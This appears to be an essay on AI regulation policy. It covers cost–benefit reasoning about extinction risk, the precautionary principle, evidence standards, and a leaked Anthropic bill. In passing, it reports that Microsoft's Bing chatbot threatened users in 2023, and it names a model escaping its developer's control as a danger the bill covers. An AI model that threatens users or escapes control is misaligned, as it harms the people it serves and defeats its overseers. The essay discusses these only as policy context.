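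Kuran and Sunstein described good safeguards as a form of precommitment, in which people settle the rules before the pressure starts. AI companies do this when they promise to take certain precautions if a model reaches a stated level of ability. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for such promises in 2025. That year several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies could add these safeguards without waiting for people to be frightened or for proof that someone was making a weapon.

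Most of these promises are voluntary, though, and a company can change its own threshold when a competitor gets ahead. The pressure here is mostly to do too little, whereas Kuran and Sunstein worried about pressure to do too much.

### A stronger review office in the White House

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the rules that federal agencies propose. Kuran and Sunstein wanted it to set priorities among risks, investigate doubtful claims, publicise its findings and make sure that neglected dangers got attention. But OIRA serves the president, and its role had already changed between the Reagan and Clinton administrations. President Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order suggests that such an office's approach to AI would also change between administrations.

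OIRA also has no power over state laws, which contain many of the binding American rules on advanced AI. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but does not compare AI's dangers with others.

The ordinary process for writing federal rules is calmer than the politics around it. Agencies must invite and consider public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It excluded copies sent by mass campaigns because earlier research had found that they have little measurable influence on final rules. For comments of the same length, businesses offered less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study counted references without judging their quality, but its results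 don't suggest that companies are overwhelming officials with technical detail. A cascade is more likely to influence Congress or the president, who can act without this process.

### Weighing costs when nobody knows the probability

Kuran and Sunstein relied most on cost–benefit analysis to keep regulation steady during a scare. In one of their examples, American officials considered requiring a separate safety seat for every small child on a plane. The proposal failed after analysis showed that some families would drive instead and that more people would die.

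Here is how the method might work for AI, with invented numbers. Suppose a rule requires government tests before a company releases a very powerful model, and costs $20 billion a year for ten years, or $200 billion in all. Suppose it would reduce the chance of extinction in that decade by a tenth, whatever that chance is. Count only the 340 million people in the United States, and value each life at $10 million, which is roughly what American regulators do. Losing everyone would then cost $3,400 trillion. If *p* is the chance of extinction without the rule, the expected benefit is

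*p* × 0.1 × $3,400 trillion = *p* × $340 trillion

| Chance of extinction in the decade (*p*) | Expected benefit | Compared with the $200 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $340 million | Cost is about 600 times the benefit |
| 1 in 10,000 | $34 billion | Cost is about 6 times the benefit |
| 1 in 1,700 | $200 billion | Equal |
| 1 in 100 | $3.4 trillion | Benefit is 17 times the cost |
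| 1 in 20 | $17 trillion | Benefit is 85 times the cost |

So the rule is either very wasteful or a great bargain, depending on a number nobody can measure. The college graduates' estimates varied nearly a million-fold with the wording of the question, so their answers could have fallen anywhere in the table.

Expert estimates don't settle the question either. Saeri and colleagues cited a tournament in which forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is 0.3% per decade, and the rule passes easily. If the rule also delays new medicines that would have saved 100,000 Americans, its cost rises by $1 trillion and the break-even point rises to about 0.35%, so the rule narrowly fails. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for either extinction or a permanent loss of human power in the next 100 years was 5%.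 That is 0.5% per decade, so the rule passes even with the added cost.

The assumption that the rule cuts the risk by a tenth is just as much a guess. If the tests held back careful companies and a reckless one got ahead, the rule could increase the risk. It is also strange to multiply the value of a life by a whole population, because that value comes from what people will pay to avoid small dangers to themselves. The total here is more than 100 times what the American economy produces in a year.

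The exercise still helps show what people disagree about. Someone who opposes this rule must think that extinction is very unlikely, that the tests wouldn't help, or that the costs are much higher than stated. Evidence could bear on at least the last two objections.

### Sunstein on precaution and catastrophe

When the odds are unknown, many people fall back on "better safe than sorry". Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, published four years after his article with Kuran, criticizes the strong form of that idea, which forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. Forbidding things is dangerous too. Banning a drug leaves people ill, and closing a reactor may mean burning coal. Applied consistently, the principle rules out every option, including doing nothing, and so it "leads in no direction at all". It seems to give guidance only because people look at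 only some of the dangers, often the ones that come most easily to mind.

The October 2025 call to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe also puts the burden of proof on those who say it is safe. Its supporters could reply to Sunstein that they want to ban one kind of system rather than every risky activity. His objection would then depend on what the world would lose without superintelligence, or who might build it anyway.

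In the same article, he accepts that it makes sense to spend money guarding against unlikely disasters, as governments do with terrorism, and that officials should not wait until they are certain of harm.

In his 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe*, Sunstein went further. He argued that when nobody can assign probabilities and the worst outcome is catastrophic, it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided that this does not sacrifice too much. This is called the maximin rule. If the worst that can happen with strict AI rules is slower economic growth, and the worst without them is extinction, maximin favours the rules without an estimate of *p*. But if strict rules in one country could let a more reckless country build a dangerous system first, extinction is the worst outcome either way, and maximin favours neither option. People who disagree about AI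 policy often disagree about whether strict rules could have this effect.

### How much evidence to ask for

Not knowing the probability can also be a reason to hold back. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against, and that governments should not act on them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collected this and similar views. Governor Newsom said when he vetoed SB 1047 that AI rules must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, of Andreessen's investment firm, wanted no new kinds of regulation until people understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, proposed that policies that commit governments heavily should meet a high standard of evidence.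 A version of their proposal appeared in *Science* in 2025.

There is a good argument for keeping regulation steady during a scare. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that acting too early can entrench rules that don't work. Germany's closure of its reactors after Fukushima probably killed people through air pollution, and it would be hard to reverse.

Casper and colleagues replied that the evidence available to governments is already skewed, partly because companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A run of successes can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded.

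They also pointed out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had demanded more evidence to delay regulation, and quoted 1965 congressional testimony on tobacco that sounds very much like recent statements about AI. The resemblance is a reason to check for conflicts of interest, and they did find that five of the 17 researchers had ties to AI companies that the proposal had not disclosed. But the resemblance doesn't show that AI is dangerous, because people who want to delay a rule will ask for evidence whether or not the danger is real.

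Their best argument distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, for example by banning its release. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Too little evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues listed 15 such measures. By February 2025 the European Union had at least partly adopted 14 of them, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have since added several at the state level.

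Some supporters of evidence-based policy agree with much of this. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and a registry of models. The remaining disagreement is about rules that could stop a company from building or releasing something, and it is partly about how long to wait for evidence. A bill can easily take two years to become law, and at the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of the tasks that AI can do would grow about 100-fold in that time. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because waiting for conclusive data could leave people exposed to serious harm.

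Fast progress is not in itself evidence of danger, and a government that always acts because time is short will sometimes act on a false alarm. But a high standard of proof prevents over-reaction by allowing more under-reaction. That may be a good tradeoff for a food additive, which officials can ban the next year if they were wrong to allow it, but it is a much worse one for a danger that could be irreversible.

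### Judges, and the bill that Anthropic drafted

Kuran and Sunstein's last check relies on the courts. American judges can already strike down an agency's rule as arbitrary, and Kuran and Sunstein wanted them to ask whether the agency had plausible evidence that the rule would do more good than harm and that its costs were not wildly out of proportion. This check can go wrong. In 1991 an appeals court threw out the EPA's ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had ignored evidence that removing asbestos from brakes might cause more deaths than it prevented. The EPA did not ban the last form of asbestos still in use in the United States until 2024.

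In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would have given judges a much larger role. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

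*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, objected that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The government would presumably make that case itself, but it would bear the whole burden of proof.

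This is a stricter test than Kuran and Sunstein's. They wanted an agency to show that its rule was plausibly worthwhile, while Anthropic's draft would make the government prove its case from the beginning for each model. The amount of harm required is small, at 50 people, but the word "imminent" is a problem because the draft attached no probability to it. A judge who took it to mean that harm was more likely than not would have to allow a model with a one-in-ten chance of killing millions. In the invented example above, a chance of 1 in 1,700 was enough to justify a costly rule.

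The draft also relied on evaluators who would not need a licence and could certify themselves. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the companies they checked could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome checks. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators. Both bills would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Hashim thought Anthropic's bill was better on security and on models that escape containment, but it would never let the Commerce Department set its own standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

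The draft has some merit, because a power to block models could be abused. A frightened or vindictive government might use it against a company that had done nothing dangerous. Hashim saw the bill as the work of a company that the executive branch had already treated capriciously. An independent court is a sensible protection against both abuse and panic. A company spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

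The leaked draft is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's public position. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have more power to block dangerous models than current law or the bills before Congress provided. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it even harder to get a court order against such a model. After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections.
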